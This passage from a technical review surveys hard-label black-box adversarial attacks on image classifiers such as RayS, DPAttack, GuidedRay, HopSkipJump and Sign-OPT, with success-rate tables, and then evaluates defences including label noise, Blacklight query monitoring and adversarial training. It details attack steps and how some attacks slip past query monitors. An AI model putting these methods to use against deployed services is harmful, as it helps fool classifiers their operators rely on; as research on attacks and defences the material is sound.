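Successful Bayesian attacks on ResNet-50 took 46 queries on average. At most 9% of them can have needed more than 500, so the second half of the query budget added few successes. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.1, the Bayesian attack succeeded on 48.9% of images and Sign-OPT on 3.5%.

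Much of the gain comes from the choice of patterns. With an L2 limit of 20 on ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 66.7% of images with low-frequency waves and 33.3% with random patterns. Giving Sign-OPT a low-frequency search space raised its success rate from 43.5% to 56.0%.

Shukla and colleagues did not test RayS. They note that it suits only L∞ attacks, but several of their own tests were of this kind. In Chen and Gu's experiment on a ResNet-50 with the same limit, RayS succeeded on about half of the images within 296 queries. The Bayesian attack averaged 46 queries per success, so it must have succeeded on at least 57% of images within 296 queries. But in a later test by Liu and colleagues, also on a ResNet-50 with this limit, RayS succeeded on almost 90% of images within 1,000 queries, so it probably overtakes the Bayesian attack before the query budget is used up.

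### Better starting directions

With only a few dozen queries, an attack depends heavily on its starting direction. Liu and colleagues' DPAttack builds one without sending any queries. It cuts the image into small square blocks and uses the discrete cosine transform to write each block as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It measures how much the strength of each frequency varies between blocks. It then draws random waves with the same variation, converts them back into pixels and keeps only the sign of each pixel value.

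The idea is that classifiers are most sensitive at the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding noise to one frequency at a time in 1,000 ImageNet images. For a vision transformer, the correlation between variation and sensitivity was 0.81 in the brightness channel and about 0.9 in the two colour channels. They also describe the correlation as strong for ResNet-50, but it was only 0.03 in the brightness channel, where they found the networks most sensitive.

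Even so, the starting directions are far better than the usual ones. The table gives the L∞ distance to the boundary on ResNet-50 before any search.

| Starting direction | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 0.341 |
| Towards a random image of another class | 0.362 | 0.364 |
| All ones, as in ADBA | 0.354 | 0.339 |
| Fixed stretches of alternating sign | 0.108 | 0.072 |
| Random coloured squares | 0.091 | 0.083 |
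| Signs of matched random waves | 0.078 | 0.069 |

The fixed alternating pattern uses no information from the image, yet it performs almost as well as the matched waves. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having patches of equal sign, not from the frequency statistics.

Liu and colleagues prove that the starting direction agrees with the signs of the true gradient more often than chance if the random waves are already correlated, pixel by pixel, with a good enough approximation of the gradient. The matched variation does not supply this correlation, because zero-mean Gaussian waves are as likely to give a direction as its exact opposite. Their expected agreement with a fixed gradient is therefore no better than chance. Concentrating the waves in the right frequencies can make either the direction or its opposite agree more strongly with the gradient, which helps an attacker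 who tests both.

Like ADBA, DPAttack compares pairs of directions, but it flips whole runs of the same sign in the starting pattern instead of equal-sized blocks. With waves on 8 × 8 blocks, this reduces the number of units from about 150,000 to about 11,000. DPAttack also keeps a direction that was the only one in its pair to succeed and compares it with the next one, so it would be less prone to ADBA's mistake in the four-pixel example.

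One theorem about the search shows that, among enough random sign vectors, at least one probably has a chosen cosine with the gradient. A cosine of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image requires about 1.5 × 10¹³ vectors, with a constant in the bound set to 1 and a success probability of one half. RayS instead flips blocks and keeps the flips that work, so the bound explains little about its success. According to another theorem, following the runs takes fewer queries than halving blocks if each same-sign patch of the gradient touches few runs. Liu and colleagues measured about one run per patch for the largest gradient entries, compared with 16 or 17 halvings. In convolutional networks, however, these patches were about one pixel in size. A single pixel always lies in one run, and flipping that run also flips its other pixels, so the count does not show that the attack can give the pixel the right sign.

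The experiments are more convincing. Liu and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images with a perturbation limit of 0.05. One version of DPAttack used the block size with the best average success rate, and the other used about 15 queries to choose a block size for each image.

| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed size | DPAttack, size chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 37.0% | 39.5% |
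| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The better start helps most within the first hundred queries and no longer helps by 5,000. A CLIP-based classifier, tested on photographs of objects in unusual settings, took longer to fool. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 78.5% of these images, ADBA on 61.0% and RayS on 51.0%. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the same budget gave DPAttack 48.5% or 50.5%, depending on the version, ADBA 45.0% and RayS 44.5%. The differences on this network are uncertain, because a rate near one half measured on 200 images has a typical sampling error of 3.5 points.

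### Reaching a chosen class

All-ones and random patterns contain no information about a target class. RayS can still run as a targeted attack, but it rarely succeeds when there are many classes. *GuidedRay* tested this with 5,000 queries, and RayS succeeded on 38.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 3.0% of CIFAR-100 images and no ImageNet images.

A ray from the original image through an image of the target class is certain to reach that class. Replacing each entry of the ray's direction with its sign discards the sizes of the differences between the two images, so the new ray no longer passes through the target-class image and may miss the class. In *GuidedRay*'s measurements, these sign directions reached the target class in 38.7% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 10.1% on ImageNet, compared with 21.5% and 0.5% for sign directions computed from images of other classes.

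GuidedRay therefore tries many variants of the reference image, made by adding noise, rotating the image, cropping and enlarging it, or changing its colours. For each variant, it takes the signs of the difference from x0 as a direction and sends one query along that ray, at the variant's L2 distance from x0. RayS then starts from the first direction that reaches the target class.

The variants have to differ from each other. In sets of 200 similar directions on CIFAR-10, 38% of directions reached the target, but 27% of the sets contained no successful direction, which would have been almost impossible if the directions had succeeded independently. In the most varied sets, nearly the same share of directions succeeded (40%), but only 2% of the sets contained no successful direction. On ImageNet, even among the most varied sets, 45% contained no successful direction.

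*GuidedRay* gives no convergence theorem for this search and relies on tests on 1,000 images per dataset. The target networks were a ResNet-50 for both CIFAR datasets and a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet. Bounce, like HopSkipJumpAttack, estimates the boundary's orientation from labels. All the attacks in the table except RayS received the same single reference image.

| Dataset and limit | Queries | RayS | HopSkipJumpAttack | Bounce | GuidedRay |
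|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 1,000 | 14.1% | 8.7% | 10.8% | 31.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 5,000 | 38.9% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | 1,000 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | 5,000 | 3.0% | 16.6% | 26.1% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | 1,000 | 0% | 18.3% | 15.6% | 24.6% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | 5,000 | 0% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 40.2% |

The ImageNet limit is four times the one in Chen and Gu's experiments and lets the attack change every pixel value by up to a fifth of its range. Even so, with one reference image and 5,000 queries, the attack succeeded on only 40.2% of ImageNet images. The success rate rose to 57.9% with three reference images and 77.4% with 30. Adversarial training remained effective against the single-reference attack, which succeeded on only 5.7% of images on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, though no rival attack tested on that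 network exceeded 1.3%.

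## Methods that move along the decision boundary

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published before any of the ray-search methods, works with an adversarial image rather than the direction used in ray search. The attacker keeps this image close to the decision boundary and moves it towards the original in small steps, checking the label after each one.

### The Boundary Attack: propose, test, keep or reject

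The search starts from adversarial random noise or, in a targeted attack, from an image of the target class. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a random Gaussian change and scale its length to a fraction δ of the current distance from x0.
2. Project the changed image back onto the sphere around x0 that passes through the current image, so that the move is purely sideways. Query the result.
3. If it is adversarial, move it towards x0 by a fraction ε of the distance and query again.
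4. Keep the new image if it is still adversarial. Otherwise go back to the old one.

In the straight-boundary example, the margin is 10 at x0 and its gradient is (3, 4). Suppose the current image differs from x0 by (−3.4, 0) and δ is 0.1. With two inputs, only two sideways moves are possible. The upward one leads to (−3.38, 0.34), where the margin is 1.2, so the attacker rejects it. The downward one leads to (−3.38, −0.34), where the margin is −1.5. Moving this image inwards with ε = 0.05 reduces its distance to 3.23 and leaves it adversarial. With ε = 0.15, the distance would be 2.89, but the image would return to its original label.

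The attacker adjusts both fractions, δ for sideways moves and ε for inward moves, during the search. If the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of a sideways move, about half of these moves should stay adversarial. A much lower share means δ is too large, and a share of one half or more means the attacker can increase it. The attacker tunes ε the same way, using the share of inward moves that succeed, and stops when ε approaches zero.

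This simple procedure found perturbations nearly as small as those of white-box attacks. Brendel and colleagues compared it with DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the network by a linear classifier and steps to that classifier's boundary. The Boundary Attack's median L2 distance was 12% to 24% larger than DeepFool's on three ImageNet networks and about 2% smaller on CIFAR-10. But the attack is slow because it proposes moves blindly and rejects many of them. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), it may need hundreds of thousands of updates to find a good adversarial example for this reason.

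### HopSkipJump: labels around a boundary point

A rejected move still carries information, since it shows on which side of the boundary a nearby point lies. *HopSkipJumpAttack* collects many such answers around one boundary point and uses them to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. With r for the current distance from x0, step number t goes as follows:

1. Bisect the line between x0 and the current adversarial image, and stop at a point b just on the adversarial side.
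2. Draw 100√t random vectors u of length one and query b + δu for each, with δ = r/d.
3. Count an adversarial label as +1 and any other label as −1. Subtract the average vote from every vote, multiply each u by its result, and add them up. Scale the sum to length one and call it v.
4. Query b + ξv, starting with ξ = r/√t, and halve ξ until the image is adversarial. The next step begins from there.

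In the example with b = (−3.33, 0), the vectors (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.96, −0.28) get votes of −1, +1 and +1, because the first raises the margin and the other two lower it. Without the correction for the average vote, the vote-weighted sum is (−0.96, −1.88), whose cosine with the true normal (−0.6, −0.8) is 0.985. A step of length 3.33 in this direction, followed by a bisection back towards x0, shortens the distance from 3.33 to 2.15.

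The correction matters when b lies slightly too deep in the adversarial region. If 90% of the votes are +1, their average is 0.8, and the uncorrected sum contains 0.8 times the sum of all the random vectors, which is mostly noise. Subtracting the average from each vote removes this term.

The bisection also has to be very precise, because a random vector of length r/d has a typical component of only r/d^1.5 perpendicular to the boundary. If b were much further from the boundary than this, nearly all the probes would get the same label. The attack therefore bisects until the error is below d^−1.5 times the length of the line, which takes 26 queries on an ImageNet input with 150,528 values. At a distance of 50, each probe then changes a typical pixel value by less than a millionth. An 8-bit image file stores values in steps of 1/255 and would round almost all of these changes away, so the attack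 in this form needs a classifier that accepts unrounded values.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* compares the method with the Boundary Attack and OPT. These are the median L2 distances on a ResNet-50, for 100 ImageNet images:

| Goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| Untargeted | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| Untargeted | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
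| Targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| Targeted | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| Targeted | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

For L∞ attacks, the attacker steps along the sign of each entry of v and moves back towards x0 by limiting how much each pixel value can change. After 5,000 queries, the median L∞ distance in untargeted attacks was 0.017, compared with 0.234 for the Boundary Attack and 0.271 for OPT.

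### How HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT nearly coincide

Sign-OPT sends almost the same images as HopSkipJump. Let θ̂ be the unit vector from x0 towards b. HopSkipJump queries b + δu, on a small sphere around the boundary point. Sign-OPT turns the ray and queries at the unchanged distance r, so its images lie on a large sphere around x0. For a small turn β,

x0 + r(θ̂ + βu)/‖θ̂ + βu‖ ≈ b + rβ(u − (u · θ̂)θ̂)

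The bracket on the right is u without its component along the ray. If δ equals rβ, the two queries differ only by this component, apart from second-order terms. On an ImageNet input, the component is typically 1/388 as long as u, so nearly all the labels agree. HopSkipJump's sum estimates the whole normal, while Sign-OPT's estimates the part perpendicular to the ray, which is parallel to the gradient of the ray distance by the gradient identity. The two estimates have the same expected accuracy for a given number of queries. A hundred votes on an ImageNet input give a cosine of about 0.02 with the true normal.

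HopSkipJump also takes nearly the same steps as an attack that minimizes the ray distance. When it bisects between x0 and b + ξv, it measures the ray distance along θ̂ + (ξ/r)v. Moving from θ̂ to this new direction is a descent step on the ray distance, although the attack is not formulated in terms of that function.

Sign-OPT chooses its step length with a line search that compares distances and keeps the shortest. HopSkipJump first tries a step of ξ = r/√t and accepts the first ξ for which the image is adversarial, even if the boundary is further away along the new ray. On a flat boundary, r/√t is still close to the best step. Let a be the cosine between the current ray and the normal, and γ the cosine between v and the normal. If v is perpendicular to the ray, the new distance is shortest at ξ = rγ/a. After t steps the attack has used about 67t^1.5 votes, so a² is about 2 × 67t^1.5/(πd),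 while the latest estimate gives γ² of about 2 × 100√t/(πd). The best step is therefore about 1.2r/√t. This calculation holds only while the ray is still several times as long as the shortest one.

*DeltaBound Attack* (Rossi, 2022) combines the two families the other way round. It minimises the distance to the boundary along a ray, but searches by proposing random changes to the ray's direction, as in the Boundary Attack. It tests each new direction with one query at a slightly shorter distance, initially 2.5% shorter in the main settings, and runs a bisection only if it accepts the direction.

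### Making more of the local geometry

HopSkipJump moves along the estimated normal, but this is not the best direction for a step of limited length. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* presents a method that uses a hemisphere of radius R around b, on the adversarial side. The attacker steps to the point on the hemisphere from which moving back towards x0 reaches the boundary closest to x0. If the boundary is flat, this is the point where a line from x0 is tangent to the hemisphere, in the plane that contains x0, b and the normal. The tangent turns the ray as far as the radius allows. In the example with R = 1.67, a step to the tangent point gives a distance of 2.17, compared with 2.47 for a step along the exact normal.

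The correction shrinks with the radius. If the estimated normal is perpendicular to the ray, a radius of r/2 gives a turn of 30.0° to the tangent point and 26.6° along the normal, but at r/10 both turns are 5.7°. Since R starts at r/√t in each step, Tangent Attack should gain most in the early steps. In its targeted tests on Inception-v3, the mean distortion after 5,000 queries was 42.1, compared with 52.5 for HopSkipJump. In untargeted attacks, the figures were 15.0 and 15.5. The paper attributes the larger gain in targeted attacks to the narrow, scattered regions of target classes, which it says make their boundaries locally smoother. I would expect a narrow region to have a more sharply curved boundary, and the paper does not measure the curvature. A second version of the attack, meant for curved boundaries, replaces the hemisphere with half of a slender ellipsoid, but this made little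 difference on ImageNet.

*GeoDA* (Rahmati et al., 2020) relies on the observation that the decision boundary usually has a small mean curvature near images. If the boundary were exactly flat, its normal would be the same everywhere, and the shortest ray from the original image x0 to the boundary would follow that normal. GeoDA therefore estimates the normal at a boundary point and sends a new ray from x0 in that direction, instead of adding a small step to the old ray. It repeats this at the new boundary point, where a flat approximation should be more accurate. The paper also derives how to divide a fixed number of queries between the rounds. The drawback is that each new ray depends only on the latest estimate, whereas HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT build on earlier steps. On a flat boundary, the new ray's length is the shortest distance divided by γ, the cosine of the angle between the estimated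 and true normals, however good the previous ray was.

*SurFree* (2020) searches along random directions instead of estimating the normal. The attacker picks a random direction perpendicular to the ray and searches the plane that contains both. If the boundary is flat, it crosses this plane in a straight line through b. The point on the line nearest to x0 forms a right angle with x0 and b, so by Thales' theorem it lies on the circle whose diameter runs from x0 to b. In the example, this point is (−1.2, −1.6). The attacker can therefore find the best point by varying a single angle. On a flat boundary, fully searching one random direction is as useful as π/2, or about 1.6, sign queries. Finding the angle takes more queries than that, so the geometry alone cannot make SurFree faster than Sign-OPT. SurFree also builds its random directions from low-frequency waves.

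*Triangle Attack* (2021) also searches random planes using low frequencies. Two corners of its triangle are the original image x0 and the current adversarial image, and the attacker adjusts the angles until the third corner is adversarial and closer to x0. The attack doesn't need a binary search to find a point exactly on the boundary.

*CGBA* (2023) combines the circle with an estimated normal. It searches along a semicircle between b and x0 in the plane containing the ray and the estimate. The arc ends at x0, which has the original label, so if the first part of the arc is adversarial, bisection along it must find a label change, whatever the shape of the boundary. Every point on the arc is closer to x0 than b is, because a turn by an angle φ puts it at a distance of r cos φ. Unlike a HopSkipJump step, a CGBA step therefore cannot increase the distortion. On a flat boundary, the crossing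 is the best point in the plane, so one bisection replaces a line search. A variant, CGBA-H, is for targeted attacks.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *TtBA*, choose the step length by comparing the distance to the boundary along two rays. They mix the current direction with the estimated normal, using a weight k, and bisect to find the value, k_bridge, at which the boundary is equally far along the mixed and current directions. The distance is shorter for weights between 0 and k_bridge, and they observed that two thirds of k_bridge gives a nearly optimal direction.

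The two-thirds rule is empirical. If the boundary is flat and the estimate is perpendicular to the ray, the distance is a symmetric function of the turning angle around its minimum, so the best turn is exactly half the turn that restores the old distance. For small turns, making two thirds of that full turn would still achieve eight ninths of the possible reduction. Two thirds would be a better choice than half where the distance falls slowly and then rises steeply, which can happen on a curved boundary. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier attacks on most of the networks they tested, across five datasets including ImageNet.

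### Both families against the same network

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* tested several of these attacks on a vision transformer with the same 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the mean L2 distortion.

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
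| HopSkipJump | 19.4 | 5.6 | 44.9 | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| Tangent Attack | 19.9 | 5.7 | 36.5 | 12.9 | 8.6 |
| GeoDA | 12.9 | 6.3 | not available | not available | not available |
| SurFree | 19.0 | 6.3 | 53.1 | 16.9 | 9.2 |
| Sign-OPT | 25.3 | 4.6 | 41.9 | 13.9 | 8.3 |

In untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump had a lower distortion than Sign-OPT after 1,000 queries (37.8 against 51.1), but this lead shrank and was gone by 5,000. At 2,000 queries, only Triangle Attack (12.1) had a lower distortion than GeoDA among the attacks without a surrogate model. By 10,000 queries, GeoDA had fallen behind both HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. This pattern is expected of an attack that rebuilds its ray from the latest estimate.

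HopSkipJump's early lead over Sign-OPT in untargeted attacks probably comes more from its starting image than from how it follows the boundary. Sign-OPT uses some of its first queries in these attacks to compare random directions. In the targeted tests, where every attack started from the same image, Sign-OPT was already ahead after 1,000 queries, with 55.9 against HopSkipJump's 61.5 (lower is better). Tangent Attack did better than both, with 52.1. Tangent Attack's advantage over HopSkipJump fell from 19% at 2,000 queries to 4% at 20,000, as expected from the geometry of shrinking steps.

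*Boosting Ray Search Procedure* says ray search drew modest interest because it had not surpassed boundary methods in query efficiency. The paper's own results on this transformer contradict that efficiency claim for Sign-OPT, at least in untargeted attacks with 5,000 queries or more.

The order differs on other networks. In the experiments reported with Tangent Attack, HopSkipJump had lower distortion than Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks on all four ImageNet networks. The gap was largest on a ResNet-101, where HopSkipJump's distortion was 4.0 and Sign-OPT's was 6.1. In targeted attacks on PyramidNet-272, a CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump had a mean distortion of 2.5 after 2,000 queries, compared with 4.3 for Sign-OPT. These experiments used the original Sign-OPT. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure* made Sign-OPT's random vectors perpendicular to each other, but this should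 change little with so many input dimensions.

The transformer results also can't show which part of an attack explains its performance. SurFree and Triangle Attack differ from HopSkipJump in both their geometry and their use of low frequencies, and a low-frequency search space improved HopSkipJump itself in the ImageNet tests by Garcia and colleagues. The comparison omits CGBA, TtBA and the original Boundary Attack. The means may also obscure differences in behaviour between easy and hard images, since a few very distorted images can raise a mean without affecting the median that *HopSkipJumpAttack* reports.

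Park, Miller and McLaughlin's *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) introduces SQBA, which adds surrogate gradients to HopSkipJump. SQBA starts with the surrogate's gradients and switches to label votes only when progress stalls.

### What the convergence theorem covers

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure* says that methods which move along the boundary lack convergence guarantees. *HopSkipJumpAttack* proves a convergence theorem, but for an idealised version of the attack. The theorem assumes a two-class classifier, a twice-differentiable margin whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, and an attacker who knows the exact gradient. If the step length in round t is r·t^−q, with q strictly between ½ and 1, then the cosine between the ray and the boundary's normal approaches 1, differing from it by at most order t^(q−1).

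The limit is a ray that meets the boundary at a right angle. The ray's direction is a stationary point of the ray distance, so the theorem gives the same kind of result as the theorems for OPT and Sign-OPT. *HopSkipJumpAttack* warns that a targeted attack may get stuck in a bad local minimum if it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class.

The attack as run differs from the idealised version in two ways. First, its initial step length is r/√t, which corresponds to q = ½, just outside the permitted range. The proof requires the squares of the relative step lengths to have a finite sum, but for q = ½ they are 1/t, whose sum is infinite. Second, the attacker has only an estimate of the normal.

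A second theorem deals with the estimate, but only with its average over all random vectors. With L for the rate at which the margin's gradient can change, the cosine between this average and the true gradient ∇m is at least

1 − (9/8)(Lδd/‖∇m‖)²

With δ = r/d, d cancels, leaving 1 − (9/8)(Lr/‖∇m‖)². This bound is useful if the boundary bends little over a distance of r, but it is negative and uninformative if Lr exceeds about 0.94‖∇m‖. It does not guarantee that any single estimate is accurate, and no theorem in the paper covers noisy estimates together with the steps based on them.

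The criticism is therefore correct for HopSkipJump as attackers run it, but too broad for the method in general. The theorems for ray search cover gradients estimated from labels, but they assume that the ray distance is smooth. HopSkipJump's votes and Sign-OPT's signs are nearly the same measurements, so an attacker could give HopSkipJump a guarantee under the same assumption by choosing ξ with a line search on the distance, though this would make it almost identical to Sign-OPT.

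## What defenders can change: labels, query monitoring and training

Every attack described so far uses only the labels the target network returns. If a defence leaves every image's label unchanged, the ray distance g(θ) stays the same in every direction, and so does the size of the smallest adversarial change. A provider can stop returning logits, round the probabilities or multiply all the logits by a positive number without moving the decision boundary. These measures can still increase the number of queries an attacker needs, because they remove or distort the scores that a more query-efficient attack would use.

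### Misleading or missing scores

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the logits by a random factor before the service computes its probabilities. In the two-pixel example from the first section, raising or lowering the first pixel by 0.01 gives a margin of 0.42 or 0.38, so the estimated slope is 2. If the random factors for these two queries are 0.5 and 1.5, the attacker sees margins of 0.21 and 0.57 and calculates a slope of −18. Both images still get the label "cat".

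Other defences deliberately mislead the attacker. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) adjusts the logits so that the attacker's loss follows a sine-like curve or a line that slopes the wrong way. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) changes the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker estimates from them points away from the true one. It limits the total change and keeps the top class, so accuracy does not fall.

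Dashtbani and colleagues report that random scaling improves robustness to the score-based Square Attack by up to 80% but does not work against hard-label attacks. No defence that leaves every top label unchanged works against hard-label attacks, because the attacker can ignore the altered scores. Such a defence protects a model no better than returning only the label would, but it still gives honest users a usable confidence score.

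Attacks need more queries when a classifier returns only the label, as the targeted attacks by Ilyas and colleagues showed. More recently, *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared SignFlip, a hard-label attack, with AutoAttack, a standard robustness test with full access to the model. It used untargeted attacks on four adversarially trained networks, with 5,000 ImageNet images and an L∞ limit of 4/255, or about 0.016.

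| Network | SignFlip (labels) | Square Attack (scores) | AutoAttack (full access) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.6% | 20.6% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 16.1% | 43.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 3.8% | 15.1% | 42.9% |
| Swin-L | 1.7% | 8.7% | 26.0% |

Square Attack succeeded about four to five times as often as SignFlip. The two attacks have different designs, so the ratio does not measure the value of the scores alone.

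Newer hard-label attacks have made withholding scores a weaker defense. Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack on four commercial image-labelling services, using only the top label and an L∞ perturbation limit of 0.05. The version that chooses its block size for each image succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, depending on the service, and the median successful attack took 21 to 23 queries.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

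A defender can hinder a hard-label attack directly only by changing some of the labels. Suppose a service gives a wrong answer to 10% of queries, chosen independently at random. An eight-step bisection then has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of receiving at least one wrong answer, and a 13-step bisection has a 75% chance.

A wrong label causes the largest error when it comes early in the search. In the straight-boundary example, the distance to the boundary along (−1, 0) is 3.33. If the attacker bisects between 0 and 5, the first query, at 2.5, should return the original label. If the service returns an adversarial label instead, the attacker keeps the lower half of the interval. Even if every later answer is correct, the search converges to 2.5, an error of 0.83. Eight correct answers would have left an error of at most 0.02.

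The result is also too short, which cannot happen with reliable labels. The attacker wrongly believes that the image at 2.5 is adversarial. If they send sign queries at that distance, every slightly turned ray is still well short of the boundary, so the answers contain no information about which way to turn.

When the distance is right, sign queries tolerate random errors much better than bisection does. A vote that is wrong 10% of the time averages 0.8 times the correct vote, so the estimated gradient's expected cosine with the true one falls by a fifth. The attacker can compensate with about 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many sign queries. Bisection can also recover if the service draws a new random answer each time it receives the same image. Sending every image five times and taking the majority label reduces the chance of at least one mistake in eight bisection steps from 57% to 7%, but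 takes 40 queries instead of eight.

Honest users would also get wrong answers 10% of the time, which few services could accept. Practical defences therefore add a little noise, which changes labels mainly near the boundary. Dashtbani and colleagues describe versions that add the noise to the input image, the logits, the network's parameters or the output of its inner layers.

If the defender adds noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, an image at distance D from a flat boundary gets the label from the other side with probability Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This is the same formula as for noisy copies earlier. The probability is 50% on the boundary, 16% at a distance of σ and 2% at 2σ. If σ is 0.02, the early steps of a bisection between 0 and 5 are almost always correct, and mistakes become common only within a few hundredths of the boundary.

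This kind of noise disrupts sign queries more, because they test images extremely close to the boundary. On an ImageNet input, a turn of 0.01 may change the ray distance by only about 0.0001. With σ at 0.02, an image 0.0001 beyond the boundary gets the adversarial label 50.2% of the time, and one the same distance short of it gets that label 49.8% of the time. Because the two rates are so close, matching the accuracy of noise-free signs would take roughly 60,000 times as many queries. An attacker can get clearer answers with larger turns, so the actual increase is smaller.

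Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, tested whether random answers still hinder an attacker who expects them. They note that attacks designed for fixed answers often fail on classifiers with random ones. Their version of HopSkipJumpAttack adjusts the number of queries to the noise level. This keeps its results as good as the original's, and it needs hardly any more queries when there is little noise. Existing randomised defences added almost no robustness against this attack. A defender who tests a noisy classifier only with an ordinary hard-label attack may therefore mistake the attack's failure for robustness.

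According to Dashtbani and colleagues, adding noise to the input also lowers accuracy slightly, as other randomised defences commonly do. The flat-boundary formula shows why this is hard to avoid. Stronger noise disturbs the attacker's queries over a wider band around the boundary, but it also changes the labels of more legitimate images within that band.

Fixed changes to the input, such as resizing, have a similar weakness. Djilani and colleagues cite a study in which preprocessing made attacks seven times less effective when the attacker did not know about it, but attacks that accounted for the preprocessing easily overcame it.

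### Recognising an attack by its queries

Hard-label attacks send many nearly identical images. After a binary search for the decision boundary has halved an interval of length 5 eight times, the next query is only about 0.01 from the previous one. Spread evenly over an ImageNet input, that difference changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of one step in an 8-bit image file. Sign-OPT also sends 200 versions of one image at every step, each with the perturbation in a slightly different direction. A service that stores recent queries can look for such clusters and refuse to answer, or suspend the account.

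*Blacklight* (2020) finds near-duplicate queries using fingerprints, which are short codes computed by hashing each image. Similar images tend to share parts of their fingerprints, so the service can match them without comparing every pixel. *Blacklight* reports that it often detects an attack after a handful of queries, when the attack would need several thousand to succeed. It also tested idealised attackers who know the exact gradient at every query, and detected all of the attacks modelled on Carlini and Wagner's method and 81% of those modelled on projected gradient descent.

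Liu and colleagues tested newer hard-label attacks against Blacklight on a vision transformer, allowing at most 100 queries per image. They used Blacklight's official ImageNet settings, with an alarm threshold of 25 matching hashes. The table gives results for the attacks in their ordinary form. Bounce appears twice because they tested it with two kinds of starting image.

| Attack | Runs detected | Queries before detection |
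|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 100% | 9 |
| Bounce, random start | 100% | 9 |
| Bounce, targeted start | 95% | 8 |
| TtBA | 100% | 11 |
| RayS | 100% | 5 |
| ADBA | 100% | 2 |
| DPAttack, fixed block size | 78% | 15.7 |
| DPAttack, size chosen per image | 76.5% | 20.3 |

The first six rows suggest that monitoring works very well against attacks that need hundreds of queries. It works less well against DPAttack, which can finish early. With a fixed block size, DPAttack succeeded undetected on 22% of images, and these successes took 11 queries on average. With a block size chosen per image, it succeeded undetected on 24.5%, with an average of 17 queries.

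A query monitor can also flag honest users, who sometimes send similar images, such as the same photograph twice, several shots from one burst or consecutive frames of a video. Tests that use only attacks don't measure how often this happens. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more of these uploads. *Blacklight* predicts both rates with a mathematical model of its fingerprints.

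Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If a service receives a million honest images a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 1,000 false alarms. If there are also ten attacks that day and the monitor catches them all, only about 1% of the alarms are real, so automatically suspending every flagged account would mostly punish honest users.

*Blacklight* reported high robustness to a range of countermeasures, but Liu and colleagues later found in tests that adaptive attackers weakened such systems.

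### Moving the boundary away

Adversarial training changes g itself. During training, the defender repeatedly attacks the current network, usually with full access to its gradients, and adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. If this works, images within the training limit stay in their original class, and the boundary moves further away.

In the straight-boundary example, the margin at x0 is 10 and its gradient has length 5, so the boundary is 2 away. If training halves the gradient but keeps the margin at 10, the nearest boundary point is 4 away, and the distance to the boundary doubles along every ray that reaches it.

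Djilani and colleagues tested 13 black-box attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one with adversarial training and one without, using a perturbation limit of 4/255. On the ordinary network, all the attacks except SignFlip and one other succeeded on more than 40% of images. On the adversarially trained network, no attack reached 17%. When the researchers raised the limit to 16/255 and doubled the budgets of the query-only attacks, the difference between the networks shrank, as one would expect if adversarial training moves the boundary by a limited distance.

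In tests with 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues also found that hard-label attacks succeeded less often on an adversarially trained network. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 20.5% of images on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 10.5% on an adversarially trained WideResNet. TtBA succeeded on 32.5% and 3.5%, respectively, and RayS succeeded about half as often on the adversarially trained network. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in architecture as well as training. No attack in the test had a success rate above 22.5% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

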